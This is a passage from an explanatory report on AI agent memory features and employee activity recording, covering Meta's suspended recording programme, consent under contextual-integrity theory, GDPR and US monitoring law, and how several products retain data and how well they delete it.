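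Meta confirmed the exposure but said it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed the data. An angry employee quoted in TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) also saw no evidence of malicious access, but objected that the data "wasn't locked down as originally promised". Access controls clearly failed, but it is not known whether anyone misused the data, how many people viewed it, or how long it had been open before 18 June.

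MCI could have captured employees' personal tax and medical records, but nobody has confirmed that they were in the exposed databases. Quartz overstates what became visible by listing these records as exposed, citing one employee's account. In the comment that Ticong quotes, the employee described having opened such records on a work computer, "as have many thousands of employees".

### Automating jobs and choosing layoffs

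Meta recorded its employees' computer use to train agents to do office work. Employees had written their emails to get work done with colleagues, not to train a model, and at first they could not refuse this new use. Many feared that the agents would replace them.

They had some grounds for this. In August, Reuters revealed a plan called Project OT, which Zuckerberg and senior colleagues devised in January. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with AI taking over daily work and small groups of staff supervising it. According to Arise News, Meta confirmed that the project existed but described it as scenario planning and stressed that the 60% applied to individual teams, not the whole company. The project also involved reassigning employees to produce training data for AI models.

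This shows that Meta was seriously considering replacing much of its employees' work with AI, but it doesn't show that MCI's recordings made any job cuts possible. Internal data reportedly showed that the agents weren't delivering the expected productivity gains. On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round of layoffs in November, according to the Reuters account quoted in Slashdot's *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart*.

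On 13 July, 26 employees sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, California. According to Fortune (2026), they claim that the company chose whom to lay off using internal AI systems, keystroke and activity data, counts of how much staff used AI, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. They argue that this disadvantaged people on medical, parental or family leave, who couldn't accumulate many of these scores while away.

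The complaint alleges that MCI captured browser history, email and, in some cases, voice, video and location, as HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports. Meta responded that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts", according to Fox Business' *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*.

If the allegation about MCI is true, Meta broke its promise to use the data only for training. The timing casts some doubt on it, because Meta announced MCI only four weeks before the layoffs, though the complaint alleges that the monitoring began before the announcement. Meta would also have struggled to rank individuals if it had really separated the data from their identities. The exposed records included performance data, but MCI could have captured that from a manager's screen, so this doesn't show that Meta used the recordings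 to judge anyone.

### The position since September

In mid-September MCI was still suspended, not cancelled, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), a retrospective published on 28 October, found no change after that. Kasriel had told staff that Meta would restart the programme only once it was confident in its data protection controls, but also that Meta already had enough data to evaluate the programme's long-term value.

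It is unclear whether Meta trained any models on the recordings. The company has not explained how it used them, and Token Runner found that published accounts contradict each other.

Making MCI optional would solve only part of the consent problem. Unless Meta changed what the software captures, employees who opted in would also hand over messages from colleagues who had not volunteered.

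## Whose consent is needed, and can it be freely given?

When Marta turns on Computer History, she can consent to what OpenAI does with her own activity, but not on behalf of the designers whose overtime she corrects or the client who emails her. If her firm asked her to turn it on, even her own consent may not be freely given, because refusing an employer can have consequences.

### Why one person can't agree for everyone on the screen

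The idea of contextual integrity comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that two kinds of norm govern information in every setting. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal, and norms of distribution cover who may pass it on and to whom. Breaking either kind violates privacy.

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), a short explainer of the theory, gives the example of patients, who are expected to discuss their physical condition with a doctor but not their salary. By the same reasoning, a doctor who repeated the diagnosis to the patient's employer would break a norm of distribution, even though the patient had disclosed it willingly.

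Nissenbaum (2007) includes people's roles and "transmission principles" among the theory's key elements. A transmission principle is the condition on which information passes from one person to another, such as consent, confidentiality or legal duty. Marta sees her designers' overtime because her job requires it, not because they chose to let her see it. That requirement doesn't extend to giving a copy to an AI company.

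| On Marta's screen | Whom it concerns | Why she can see it | Can she agree to the capture alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | The designers | The firm has to pay them | No |
| Client email | The client, and anyone the client mentions | They are arranging a delivery | Only for what she wrote about herself |
| Medical portal | Marta | She is the patient | Yes, unless the page names someone else |
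| Project board | Her colleagues | They are coordinating work | No, though the firm may have rules that allow it |

The theory doesn't require everyone's permission for every new use. Marta's email program already stores and indexes the client's message, and the client expects that. In her 2004 article, Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default, but argues that a new practice can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. A client might be glad that Marta's agent remembers the delivery date. The benefit to the designers is less clear when that agent can also recall their overtime.

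The theory is less helpful where people haven't yet formed shared expectations, and few people have any about AI memory. It still explains why Marta's click settles so little of the consent question. Her permission is real, but other people set the conditions under which she received most of the information on her screen.

### How products ask the user

Computer History has one of the more careful consent designs. It is off by default and requires a separate setting, Memories, to be on. In a company, an administrator must allow it before an employee can opt in. Enterprise administrators can allow it for selected roles only, and IT Brief Australia reports that allowing it doesn't turn it on for anyone. Kaspersky, though critical of the feature overall, notes that users must read warnings and confirm a series of macOS prompts before it starts.

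The user then decides which apps and websites to cover, by listing either the ones to exclude or the only ones to include. If Marta uses an exclusion list, she has to think of every sensitive site in advance, because any she forgets will be recorded. Forgetting to add a site to an inclusion list would only be less convenient for her. Constantin reports that OpenAI recommends excluding anything that handles health, financial or personal data. Taken literally, that would rule out four of Marta's five tabs, since even the project board shows her colleagues' names.

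Consenting to memory is different from consenting to model training, and OpenAI offers separate settings for the two. In its Atlas browser, which has since closed, users opted in to browser memories. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* describes a separate setting, also off by default, that let the company train its models on the pages users visited.

The separation was incomplete because a user's permission to train on chats also covered any browser memories that informed those chats. Computer History has the same gap. According to Constantin, OpenAI doesn't train on the memory files, but when a memory comes up in a later chat, that chat's contents may become training data, depending on the user's settings.

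If Marta used a personal Pro account with chat training on, her afternoon request for a note to the client could turn part of the client's email into training data, though neither of them had chosen that. This is less likely on a company account, because OpenAI says in *Your Year with ChatGPT* that it doesn't train on business customers' content by default.

Some settings are on by default. Atlas sent OpenAI diagnostic logs, which could include technical details and publicly known web addresses, unless the user turned them off. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, the browser was available to every Business workspace without an administrator's approval, while Enterprise customers had to enable it. Computer History requires an administrator's approval on both plans.

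Under the GDPR, a company can't treat silence, inactivity or a pre-ticked box as consent. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in 2019 to Planet49, a company whose online lottery had a pre-ticked box accepting advertising cookies. So a setting that is on by default doesn't show that a European user consented. The setting can still be legal if the company has another lawful basis for using the data, but the EU's ePrivacy rules generally require consent to read information from someone's device unless the service they asked for needs it.

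Other designs give users a choice each time the software uses a memory. Firefox's Smart Window shows which memories went into a request and lets the user run it again without them, according to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*. By then the model has already received the memories, so the user is correcting the answer more than giving permission. Since June 2026, ChatGPT Business has also listed the sources behind a personalised answer, and users can mark one as not relevant. OpenAI warns that the accompanying memory summary may not include everything ChatGPT can use.

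### What users think they are agreeing to

Consent has to be informed, but a small interview study suggests that many users don't know how AI memory works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, whom they recruited through online questionnaires. The interviews focused on ChatGPT's memory.

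Participants had very different ideas about how memory worked. Some believed it lasted only for a single conversation. Others thought the company added their chats to the model's training data, where strangers might be able to reach them. A third group, often with more technical knowledge, described software that picks out and summarises important points, which is the closest of the three to how such memory works. Many said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

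These mistakes affect what people disclose. Someone who thinks a new chat wipes the memory may mention an illness they would otherwise have kept private, while someone who fears that every chat becomes training data may avoid a useful feature. One participant had turned memory on and never opened the page for managing it.

Several participants removed names and account numbers before pasting text, and one refused to use memory at all. The participants wanted to approve memories before the software saved them, see which ones it had used, and choose which to use for a given task. One compared being the subject of the software's inferences to "running naked", and the participants also wanted to see and delete what it had inferred about them.

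Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more controls require more effort, and that tired users may start to ignore them. The sample was young, well educated and too small to show how common any of these views are. The interviews concerned chat memory, which at least starts with something the user typed. The participants' main defence was to remove names before pasting text, which would not protect them from software that reads the screen as they work.

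Better explanations might correct some of these beliefs, but Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that they can't fix the notice-and-consent model. The model depends on people understanding everything relevant to their choice when they make it. Agent memory makes that even harder, because much of what it reveals comes from combining facts later. When Marta clicks "Turn on", neither she nor OpenAI knows what next month's summaries will reveal about her. Nissenbaum instead proposes limits on collection and sharing that suit each setting and apply regardless of what the user has clicked.

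### Employees in Europe

European employers usually can't rely on a signed consent form. Article 6 of the GDPR gives organisations six lawful bases for using personal data:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- protecting someone's life
- a public task
- the organisation's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs only one legal basis for processing personal data, and consent is one option. Consent counts only if the person gives it freely and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. According to the GDPR's preamble, organisations should not rely on consent where one side clearly has more power.

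The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of EU privacy regulators until 2018, applied this to employment in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*. It concluded that employees can hardly ever refuse freely because they depend on their employer, so employers should normally use a legal basis other than consent. The exception is when neither giving nor refusing consent has any consequences for the employee. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, gives an example in its 2020 guidelines on consent, where a film crew wants to film in part of an office and employees who don't want to appear can use equivalent desks elsewhere in the building.

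Computer History could meet that standard if employees who declined kept the same work and the same prospects. It would fail if Marta's manager asked why her reports took longer than those of colleagues who had turned it on, or if the firm counted AI use in performance reviews. The employees suing Meta allege that the company used counts of AI use in choosing whom to lay off. A firm unsure whether it meets the standard can rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis and still let each employee decide, as a safeguard.

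That basis has limits too. In their 2017 opinion, the regulators considered it disproportionate to use software that logs remote workers' keystrokes and mouse movements and captures their screens, and thought an employer very unlikely to have a legitimate interest that would justify it. The opinion isn't binding, and because it was written about supervision, it applies much better to Meta's recording programme, which offered US staff no opt-out, than to a memory file on an employee's own Mac that the employer never opens.

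The French regulator, CNIL, reached a similar conclusion in December 2024, when it fined a small property company €40,000 over software on some employees' computers. The software took regular screenshots and recorded an employee as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without typing or mouse movement, and the company could deduct unexplained gaps from their pay. CNIL found that the company had no lawful basis for this monitoring, partly because the screenshots could capture private emails and passwords. The company had also filmed staff continuously with sound, informed them poorly and failed to assess the risks.

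Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk, which usually includes systematic monitoring of employees. The employer must describe what data it will collect and why, what could go wrong, and how it will reduce the risk. Where appropriate, it must also ask the people affected, or their representatives, for their views.

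RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work*, an opinion article about Meta's programme, advises Irish workers to ask for a copy of this assessment. Ireland's regulator will want to see it if someone complains. Workers can also make a subject access request, which obliges the employer to disclose what data it holds about them and why.

Many European employees also have a collective say. In Germany, a works council elected by employees must agree before the employer introduces technology that monitors behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it would probably cover a log of clicks and app switches. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. French employers must inform and consult their staff committee about monitoring, but don't need its agreement.

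A works council can bargain for employees so that none of them has to object alone, which addresses the power imbalance that makes individual consent doubtful. But it represents only the firm's own staff, so it has no authority to speak for Marta's client.

The EU's AI Act may add further duties, but it is uncertain when they would begin and whether they would cover a tool like Meta's. RTÉ reports that from August 2026 employers would have to assess risks and notify workers before using AI to monitor performance. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such high-risk systems to as late as December 2027. RTÉ also argues that a tool like Meta's would fall "squarely" within the rules, but the relevant category covers AI meant to evaluate workers or make decisions about them, and Meta's stated purpose was to train models.

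### Features that reached Europe late

OpenAI released several of these features later in Europe than elsewhere. Chronicle, the screenshot-based preview from April 2026, was at first unavailable in the EU, the UK and Switzerland. *Codex CLI in Europe* (2026) reports that Chronicle became available there on 16 June, along with Codex's memories and Chrome extension. Two days later, OpenAI launched Record & Replay, which turns a demonstrated task into a reusable skill, but again excluded the EU, the UK and Switzerland.

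Computer History followed on 13 August but was not available in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK or Switzerland. OpenAI made it available in all of them on 20 August, so launch-week articles that say Europeans can't use it are out of date.

OpenAI's release notes don't explain the delays or what changed. Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension* gives the outlet's own explanation for one difference, saying that Codex's memories are off by default in Europe because of stricter privacy requirements there. The later release doesn't show that a regulator approved the feature, because the GDPR doesn't generally require companies to get approval before a launch.

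### Employees in the United States

Under US law, whether an employer may monitor its staff depends mostly on whether it told them, not on whether they could refuse. Congress hasn't passed a general equivalent of the GDPR. The main federal statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, bans intercepting communications but allows it when one party consents. Employers commonly get that consent through a policy that staff accept when they join. An employee who objects can usually only look for another job, and European regulators doubt consent given under that kind of pressure.

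New York requires employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to tell new employees in writing and have them acknowledge it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules. None of these laws gives employees a right to opt out.

California goes further, and since 2023 its Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees of larger businesses. They can ask what their employer has collected about them and, with exceptions, have it deleted. The act treats the contents of someone's email and text messages as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient. Regulations in force since January 2026 also require businesses to do a risk assessment before using automated systems to infer things like an employee's performance from systematic observation. But employers generally still don't need an employee's consent to collect the data.

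### The people at the other end

A clear example of one person deciding for others is a plugin OpenAI released in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the user must install the plugin and grant three system permissions, including access to the whole disk. The people who wrote the messages don't have to approve this and aren't notified.

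The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that the plugin can function like spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout considered that word "a little too strong", because the feature is off by default and needs the user's permission, but he still saw a significant risk. End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between devices, but once the message arrives, any software with access to the device can read it.

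OpenAI lets the plugin read messages only when the user asks for something that requires them, and the plugin doesn't upload or index the full history. Chats in the desktop app stay on the computer by default. If the user stores a chat in the cloud, any messages quoted in it are stored there too, and may inform the memories kept there.

People can already forward a text or take a screenshot on their phones without the sender's permission. Walsh replies that someone who takes a screenshot betrays a confidence once, while the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. Scale also matters, because a person has to remember a message and decide to forward it, but an agent can search years of conversations in response to one vague question.

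Computer History collects information even when the user hasn't asked it anything. Kaspersky points out that if someone sends a self-destructing message, the feature can still copy the important parts into a file unless the messaging app marks its window as private. The sender's precaution can therefore fail because of a setting on the recipient's computer.

OpenAI makes users responsible for getting consent. It tells them to pause Computer History during communications unless those involved have agreed, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT can now log your Mac activity in Europe* reports that OpenAI's documentation asks for their "prior express consent". Few people could follow this consistently. A message can appear on Marta's screen before she has had a chance to ask its sender for consent. If she asked her client by email and forgot to pause the feature, it could record the client's reply even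 if the client refused.

#### What the law gives them

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone who searches family messages with an agent probably doesn't break it. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such activity, or Marta's work, where her firm is normally responsible for the client's and designers' data.

An organisation that obtains personal data from someone other than the person it concerns must normally tell that person, usually within a month, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. An AI company could plausibly rely on this exception for the thousands of people whose names appear on its users' screens, but it would then have to protect them in other ways, such as by publishing what it would otherwise have told them.

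According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data is responsible for informing users. OpenAI reportedly pays the contractors to read real chats, so if a user quotes a friend's message in a chat, a contractor could read that too.

Some recording laws require every participant's consent, though federal law and most US states allow a recording if one participant agrees. California's Invasion of Privacy Act makes it a crime to record a confidential communication without the consent of all parties and lets victims sue for $5,000 per violation.

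How this applies to agent memory is uncertain. California courts have often found that emails and online chats aren't confidential under the law, because people who write them know that the recipient gets a copy. Another part of the act covers reading messages in transit, but Computer History reads them after they arrive. Video calls are a harder case, because if Marta has live captions on, the feature can read them and create a written record of a conversation that the other person may have thought was unrecorded.

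Courts also disagree about who counts as a participant in a conversation. Some California courts treat a software supplier as a tool of the person using it, and a person can't eavesdrop on their own conversation. Others, including a federal court that let a case against Google's AI call-centre product proceed in 2025, ask whether the supplier could use the contents for its own purposes, such as training. On that reasoning, a setting that permits training could change the legal position of everyone the user talks to. In June 2025 the state senate voted to exempt recording for commercial business purposes, though such a bill also needs the assembly's approval.

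### Could notice or legitimate interest be enough?

Companies have a reasonable case for not depending on consent. If every person named in an email had to agree before software could process it, spam filters and search would be illegal. The GDPR doesn't rank consent above the other lawful bases, and the "legitimate interests" basis exists partly for situations where asking everyone is impractical. Telling people how their data is used is also valuable without consent, because they can then complain, bargain as a group, or change what they share.

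To rely on legitimate interests, an organisation must identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people affected don't outweigh it. This assessment must take into account what those people reasonably expect. They also have a right to object, but a client who doesn't know the agent's memory exists is unlikely to exercise that right.

The second requirement is probably the hardest for continuous capture to meet. Marta's agent needed the email thread and the project board to write her note. It could have opened both through a connector when she asked, without having recorded payroll or the medical portal that morning. A company would have to explain why that narrower design isn't good enough.

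Article 9 of the GDPR also bans the use of health data and other sensitive data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set. That seems to include a ten-minute record that mixes a colleague's message about an illness with a delivery date. Marta could give explicit consent for the use of her own test result, but not for the use of her colleague's health information.

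In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards and the balancing test. The change would strengthen their legal case for using ordinary personal data, but they would still have to show that they needed it.

The argument for legitimate interests is therefore strongest when an agent reads a particular message at its user's request and leaves out sensitive sources, and weakest when it records all correspondence in case some of it proves useful. Notifying only the person who turned the feature on doesn't fix that weakness, because the people they correspond with aren't told.

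## How long is the data kept, and does deletion work?

One recorded activity usually leaves several copies in different places. Each copy has its own retention period, which is how long a company or program keeps that kind of data before deleting it. Permission to record the activity doesn't determine how long these periods are.

### One test result, several copies

Suppose Marta read her test result at 9:10 on a Monday with Computer History switched on. The raw events would be deleted within 48 hours, by 9:10 on Wednesday. The memory file that OpenAI made from them would stay on her Mac until she deleted it, according to Tarre, so her agent could still find the result a year later.

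The 48-hour limit therefore applies to the detailed record of clicks and text but not to the summaries, which are easier to read and search. If the feature wrote a summary file for every ten minutes of an eight-hour day, it would add about 12,000 files in a year of 250 working days.

The test result could also end up elsewhere:

| Copy of the test result | How long it can last |
|---|---|
| Raw events on the Mac | Up to 48 hours |
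| Events sent to OpenAI for summarising | Until processing ends, unless the law requires longer |
| Memory file on the Mac | Until Marta deletes it |
| A chat that used the memory | Until she deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days |
| A backup of the Mac | Until she or the backup software removes it |
| A model trained on that chat, if her settings allow training | As long as anyone keeps the model |

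Deleting the memory file doesn't change a chat that has already used it. According to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from view at once and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless OpenAI has a legal duty to keep it or has separated it from the user's identity. Archiving a chat hides it but doesn't delete it.

Similarly, OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* explains that disconnecting an app stops future access, but data the agent already took from it can stay in a conversation until the user deletes that conversation.

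A company's systems can add more copies. The client's new delivery date might be in a search index, in a graph link between the client and the project, and in the logs that administrators use to check what agents did. Each copy may be kept for a different length of time than the email that first mentioned the date.

### Published retention periods

Most of the retention periods in the next table come from the makers' own documents: Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*; Microsoft's *Copilot Journeys* and *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space*; Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* and its privacy notice; and The Browser Company's *Installing Dia*. Perplexity's come from Gomez's help article *How long does Perplexity retain my search history*, which covers Perplexity accounts in general. For Computer History, the table gives OpenAI's periods as Tarre reports them.

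Journeys is a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser that groups visited pages into unfinished tasks. Recall saves searchable snapshots of a Windows PC's screen.

| Product | What goes automatically | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer History | Raw events, within 48 hours | Memory files, until the user deletes them |
| Gemini in Chrome | Saved activity, after 18 months by default | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |
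| Edge Journeys | Older Journeys and the data behind them, after 14 days | Ordinary browsing history |
| Recall | Snapshots, after 30, 60, 90 or 180 days if the user sets a limit | Snapshots with no time limit, until they fill their disk allowance |
| Perplexity Comet | Account data, within 30 days of the account's deletion | Data in an active account |
| Firefox Smart Window | Memories, after an unspecified "limited period" | Memories that later activity shows are still relevant |
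| Dia | Content shared to improve Dia, after 30 days | History and files on the device, which the user can delete |
| Chronicle (replaced in August 2026) | Screenshots, after 6 hours while it was running | Memory files, until the user deletes them |
| ChatGPT Atlas (retired in August 2026) | Page contents, right after summarising; summaries, within 7 days | Browser memories, until the user deleted the linked history |

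A 30-day limit can mean different things. For Dia, it is the longest the company keeps content that users share to improve the product. For Perplexity, it is how long the company may take to delete an account that could have existed for years. The entry for Perplexity's agent in Slack's app directory reads "we store data indefinitely and can delete on request". Comet also keeps browsing data on the user's computer, according to the passage of Perplexity's privacy policy that ConductAtlas quotes, and neither 30-day promise clearly covers that copy.

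Recall's default retention also varies by Windows edition. On a personal PC where the user hasn't chosen a time limit, Recall keeps snapshots until they fill the space allowed, then deletes the oldest first. The default space is 25 GB on a 256 GB machine and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more. On Enterprise and Education editions, the default limit is 90 days, according to the policy text reproduced in *Set maximum duration for storing snapshots used by Recall*.

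Users of Gemini in Chrome can change the 18-month retention period to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. If they turn off the setting that keeps their activity, Google still holds new chats for 72 hours, and they lose connections to apps such as Google Workspace. Google also logs page contents to the user's account "temporarily", but doesn't say for how long. These logs don't appear in the activity list where users delete their activity.

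Deleting activity doesn't delete chats that human reviewers have read, because Google has already disconnected them from the user's account. Meta said it couldn't delete one employee's recordings for a similar reason.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* reports that Chronicle automatically deleted screenshots after six hours. OpenAI promised this only "while Chronicle is running", so screenshots might have stayed on the disk longer if the user quit the app.

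Journeys has the shortest retention period for finished memories, at 14 days, so someone who returns to a task after three weeks may have to start again. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools* describes Journeys arriving on phones, so it is still a current product.

All these figures are the companies' own commitments, and users can't inspect the companies' servers to check that their data has been deleted.

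### What remained after Atlas closed

OpenAI kept each kind of Atlas data for a different length of time. It deleted web page contents as soon as it had summarised them, and deleted the summaries within seven days. The seven-day limit did not apply to the browser memories made from those summaries, which had no fixed end date. OpenAI kept chats from incognito windows for 30 days, separately from the user's account, to detect abuse.

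When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that deleting browsing history would delete the associated memories. Users could also archive a memory, which stopped ChatGPT from using it but didn't delete it.

However, the control for clearing history was in the browser, which OpenAI retired in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, deleting ChatGPT chats does not delete Atlas browser memories, and former users should not assume that uninstalling Atlas or changing ChatGPT's memory settings does. Browser memories were tied to the user's account, so removing the app from a Mac does not necessarily affect them.

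Former users can send requests about Atlas data through OpenAI's Privacy Portal or its support team. The retirement notice gives no date by which OpenAI will delete browser memories if the user makes no request. Someone who stopped using Atlas months before it closed, and never cleared the history, may not realise there is anything left to request. A company retiring a product that stores memories could avoid this by setting a deletion date and giving users time to export what they want.

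### Does clearing history delete Firefox's memories?

Clearing Firefox's browsing history does not delete the browser's AI memories, according to *Очистили историю в Firefox* ("Cleared your Firefox history?"; Antipov, 2026), a September article on a Russian security news site. Mozilla confirms in its documentation that deleting history and chats does not delete memories, because Firefox stores them separately.

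Users can delete the memories one at a time or all at once from a page in Firefox's settings. Antipov acknowledges this in the article, but the subtitle goes too far in calling the memories an "undeletable" imprint of the user's online life. The memories are stored on the user's device, and Mozilla says its servers keep nothing after processing.

The separation still matters because the memories can cover a period before the person started using the feature. When someone first uses Smart Window, Firefox may create memories from up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit it reaches first. If that person later clears the history, a memory such as "Plans trips to Austin" can remain even though the history no longer shows the pages it came from.

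Mozilla's approach helps people who might clear their history to hide a birthday present but still want the assistant to remember that they are vegan. But Atlas's design better suited most people's habits. They have spent years with browsers in which clearing history removed the record of what they read, so they are unlikely to look for a second list of what the assistant remembers.

Firefox's expiry rule also keeps memories of lasting interests longer, because a memory expires unless later activity shows it is still relevant. A hobby someone tried once should fade, while a subject they read about every week could stay indefinitely. Mozilla filters out sensitive topics such as health, but if the filter missed one, memories about a long illness would probably be kept longer than those about a brief one.

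Turning a feature off has different effects in different products:

| Product | What turning the feature off does |
|---|---|
| Edge Journeys | Stops collection and deletes the stored data |
| Firefox memories | Stops new memories, but Firefox can still use the old ones |
| ChatGPT's use of past chats | Schedules what it learned from those chats for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the chats and any saved memories |
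| Perplexity memory | Stops the use of memories but does not delete them |

The entry for Perplexity comes from DeleteMe, a service that removes people's data from websites. Only Microsoft's switch does what many users would expect when they turn it off.

### What complete deletion requires

If Marta wanted every trace of her test result removed from an agent's memory, she or the software would have to:

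1. Stop the collection, for example by excluding the medical portal, so that her next visit doesn't create a new memory.
2. Delete the raw capture and any chat or history entry that the software could learn from again.
3. Find every summary, inferred fact and graph link that used the result.
4. Delete the items that depend only on the result, and rewrite those that also contain something else.
5. Remove the matching entries from search indexes, which may hold their own copy of the text or a numerical version of it.
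6. Deal with copies outside the memory system, including logs, backups and data sent to other companies.
7. Check the outcome by asking the agent about the result, both directly and through tasks that would need it.

Deleting a memory's source matters because software can recreate the memory from it. OpenAI warns that if someone turns ChatGPT's memory off and then back on, ChatGPT may learn the same things from chats still in the history. To remove a remembered fact, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the fact but does not delete its sources.

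OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. DeleteMe reports that Perplexity does the same, partly to stop its software from recreating a memory straight after the user clears it. To prevent this, a company could store a scrambled fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself. That would reveal less, but a simple fingerprint wouldn't match if the software recreated the fact in different words.

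#### Finding everything derived from a source

Deletion, like access control, requires a record of where each piece of data came from. Without that record, software trying to delete a test result can search for the words "test result" but will miss a summary that says only that Marta seemed worried and booked a follow-up.

Suppose the software records the sources of each item in memory. When Marta deletes a source, the software can delete any item that came from that source alone. If an item also used other sources, the software should rewrite it from those, unless they already fully support it.

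To remove only the test result, Marta would have to rewrite the ten-minute record from her morning, because it mixes the medical portal with the client's email and the project board. Computer History lets her delete a whole timeline entry, or everything from the last ten minutes, hour or day, but either would also remove the delivery date. She could edit the plain-text file by hand, but she would have to find it first.

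When a user stops Dia from saving memories of a website, Dia also deletes its earlier memories from that site, according to The Browser Company's *What's New in Dia v0.45.0*. This is possible only if Dia has a record of which site each memory came from. Memories that combine information from several sites are harder to delete, as are memories that the agent has already repeated in a chat.

Errors in recording where facts came from add up when software summarises its own summaries. For example, a daily note might feed a weekly summary, which then feeds a long-term profile. If the software records the source correctly 90% of the time at each of the three steps, and the errors are independent, it can trace only about 73% (0.9³) of the facts in the profile to their original source. The other 27% would remain after a deletion request unless another check caught them.

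Deleted data can remain in backups, because companies rarely edit them and usually wait for them to expire. If a company restores a backup before then, it needs a list of past deletions to apply again, or the deleted data will return. The same can happen to Marta at home if her backup disk includes the memory folder.

Deletion is worth testing even when every control reports success, because Jarin and colleagues found that all five agents they studied still revealed some facts two days after full deletion.

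#### Trained models

A company can remove a chat from its training data and leave it out of the next model, but a model already trained on the chat may still retain what it learned. That model doesn't store the chat as a separate file that the company can delete. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", which adjusts a model to remove the influence of particular data, but proving that nothing remains is difficult. Perplexity tells users who opt out of training that "previously collected training data cannot be deleted or removed". Opting out is therefore most effective before the first conversation.

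### When an employee leaves

A company can usually keep the documents that a departing employee wrote for work. Its knowledge graph may also contain facts the employee never wrote down, such as whom they worked with most or which tasks they put off. Keeping everything because it was "work data" would retain those facts on the same grounds as the documents.

Suppose that Dev, the designer whose overtime affected a launch date, leaves the company. It could handle what it holds as follows:

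| What the company holds | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Dev's logged-in sessions and connectors | End them on his last day, including any that agents use |
| The launch date, learned from Dev's email | Keep it if the project plan or another work record also supports it |
| A link showing that Dev designed a product | Keep it while colleagues need it, then consider replacing his name with his role |
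| An inference that Dev works slowly in the mornings | Delete it |
| Dev's personal agent memory | Let him remove private entries and hand over work notes, then delete the rest |
| Dev's pay and overtime | Keep them in payroll for the legal period, and delete the copies in agent memory |

The company should link useful facts, such as the launch date, to a lasting source before it closes Dev's account. If it deletes Dev's mailbox first, the launch date loses its source. A system that checks current access to the original, like the one Rezazadeh and colleagues built, might then show the date to nobody. A system that relies on a copied access list might keep showing it to everyone on the old list, with no way to confirm whether it is still correct.

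When someone leaves a workplace, their data isn't necessarily deleted. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, files in a shared project stay until someone deletes the file or the project, or until a workspace retention policy removes them. If Dev uploaded a spreadsheet of client contacts, it could remain available to colleagues' chats long after he left. A skill that an agent built by watching him work could also remain, and it might include his name or usual wording.

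Belgium's data protection authority dealt with a similar problem in 2020, when it fined a small company €15,000 after the company left a former manager's email addresses active for more than two years. The authority said an employer should block a departing employee's mailbox by their last day, use an automatic reply for about a month, or up to three months where justified, and then delete the mailbox. An agent that can still search the mailbox would undermine that schedule, as would a graph of facts taken from it.

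A company can delete its inferences about a former employee and still keep the facts about projects, clients and decisions, which hold most of the value of that person's knowledge. Employers have a fair objection to deleting everything, because losing an experienced colleague's knowledge is expensive and preserving it is one of the main reasons to build a graph.

### Laws that limit how long data lasts

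Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, organisations may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. The law sets no general time limit, so a company has to choose a period and be able to justify it. Keeping data until the user deletes it is easier to justify for Marta's own preferences than for information about her designers' overtime, since the designers don't control her memory files.

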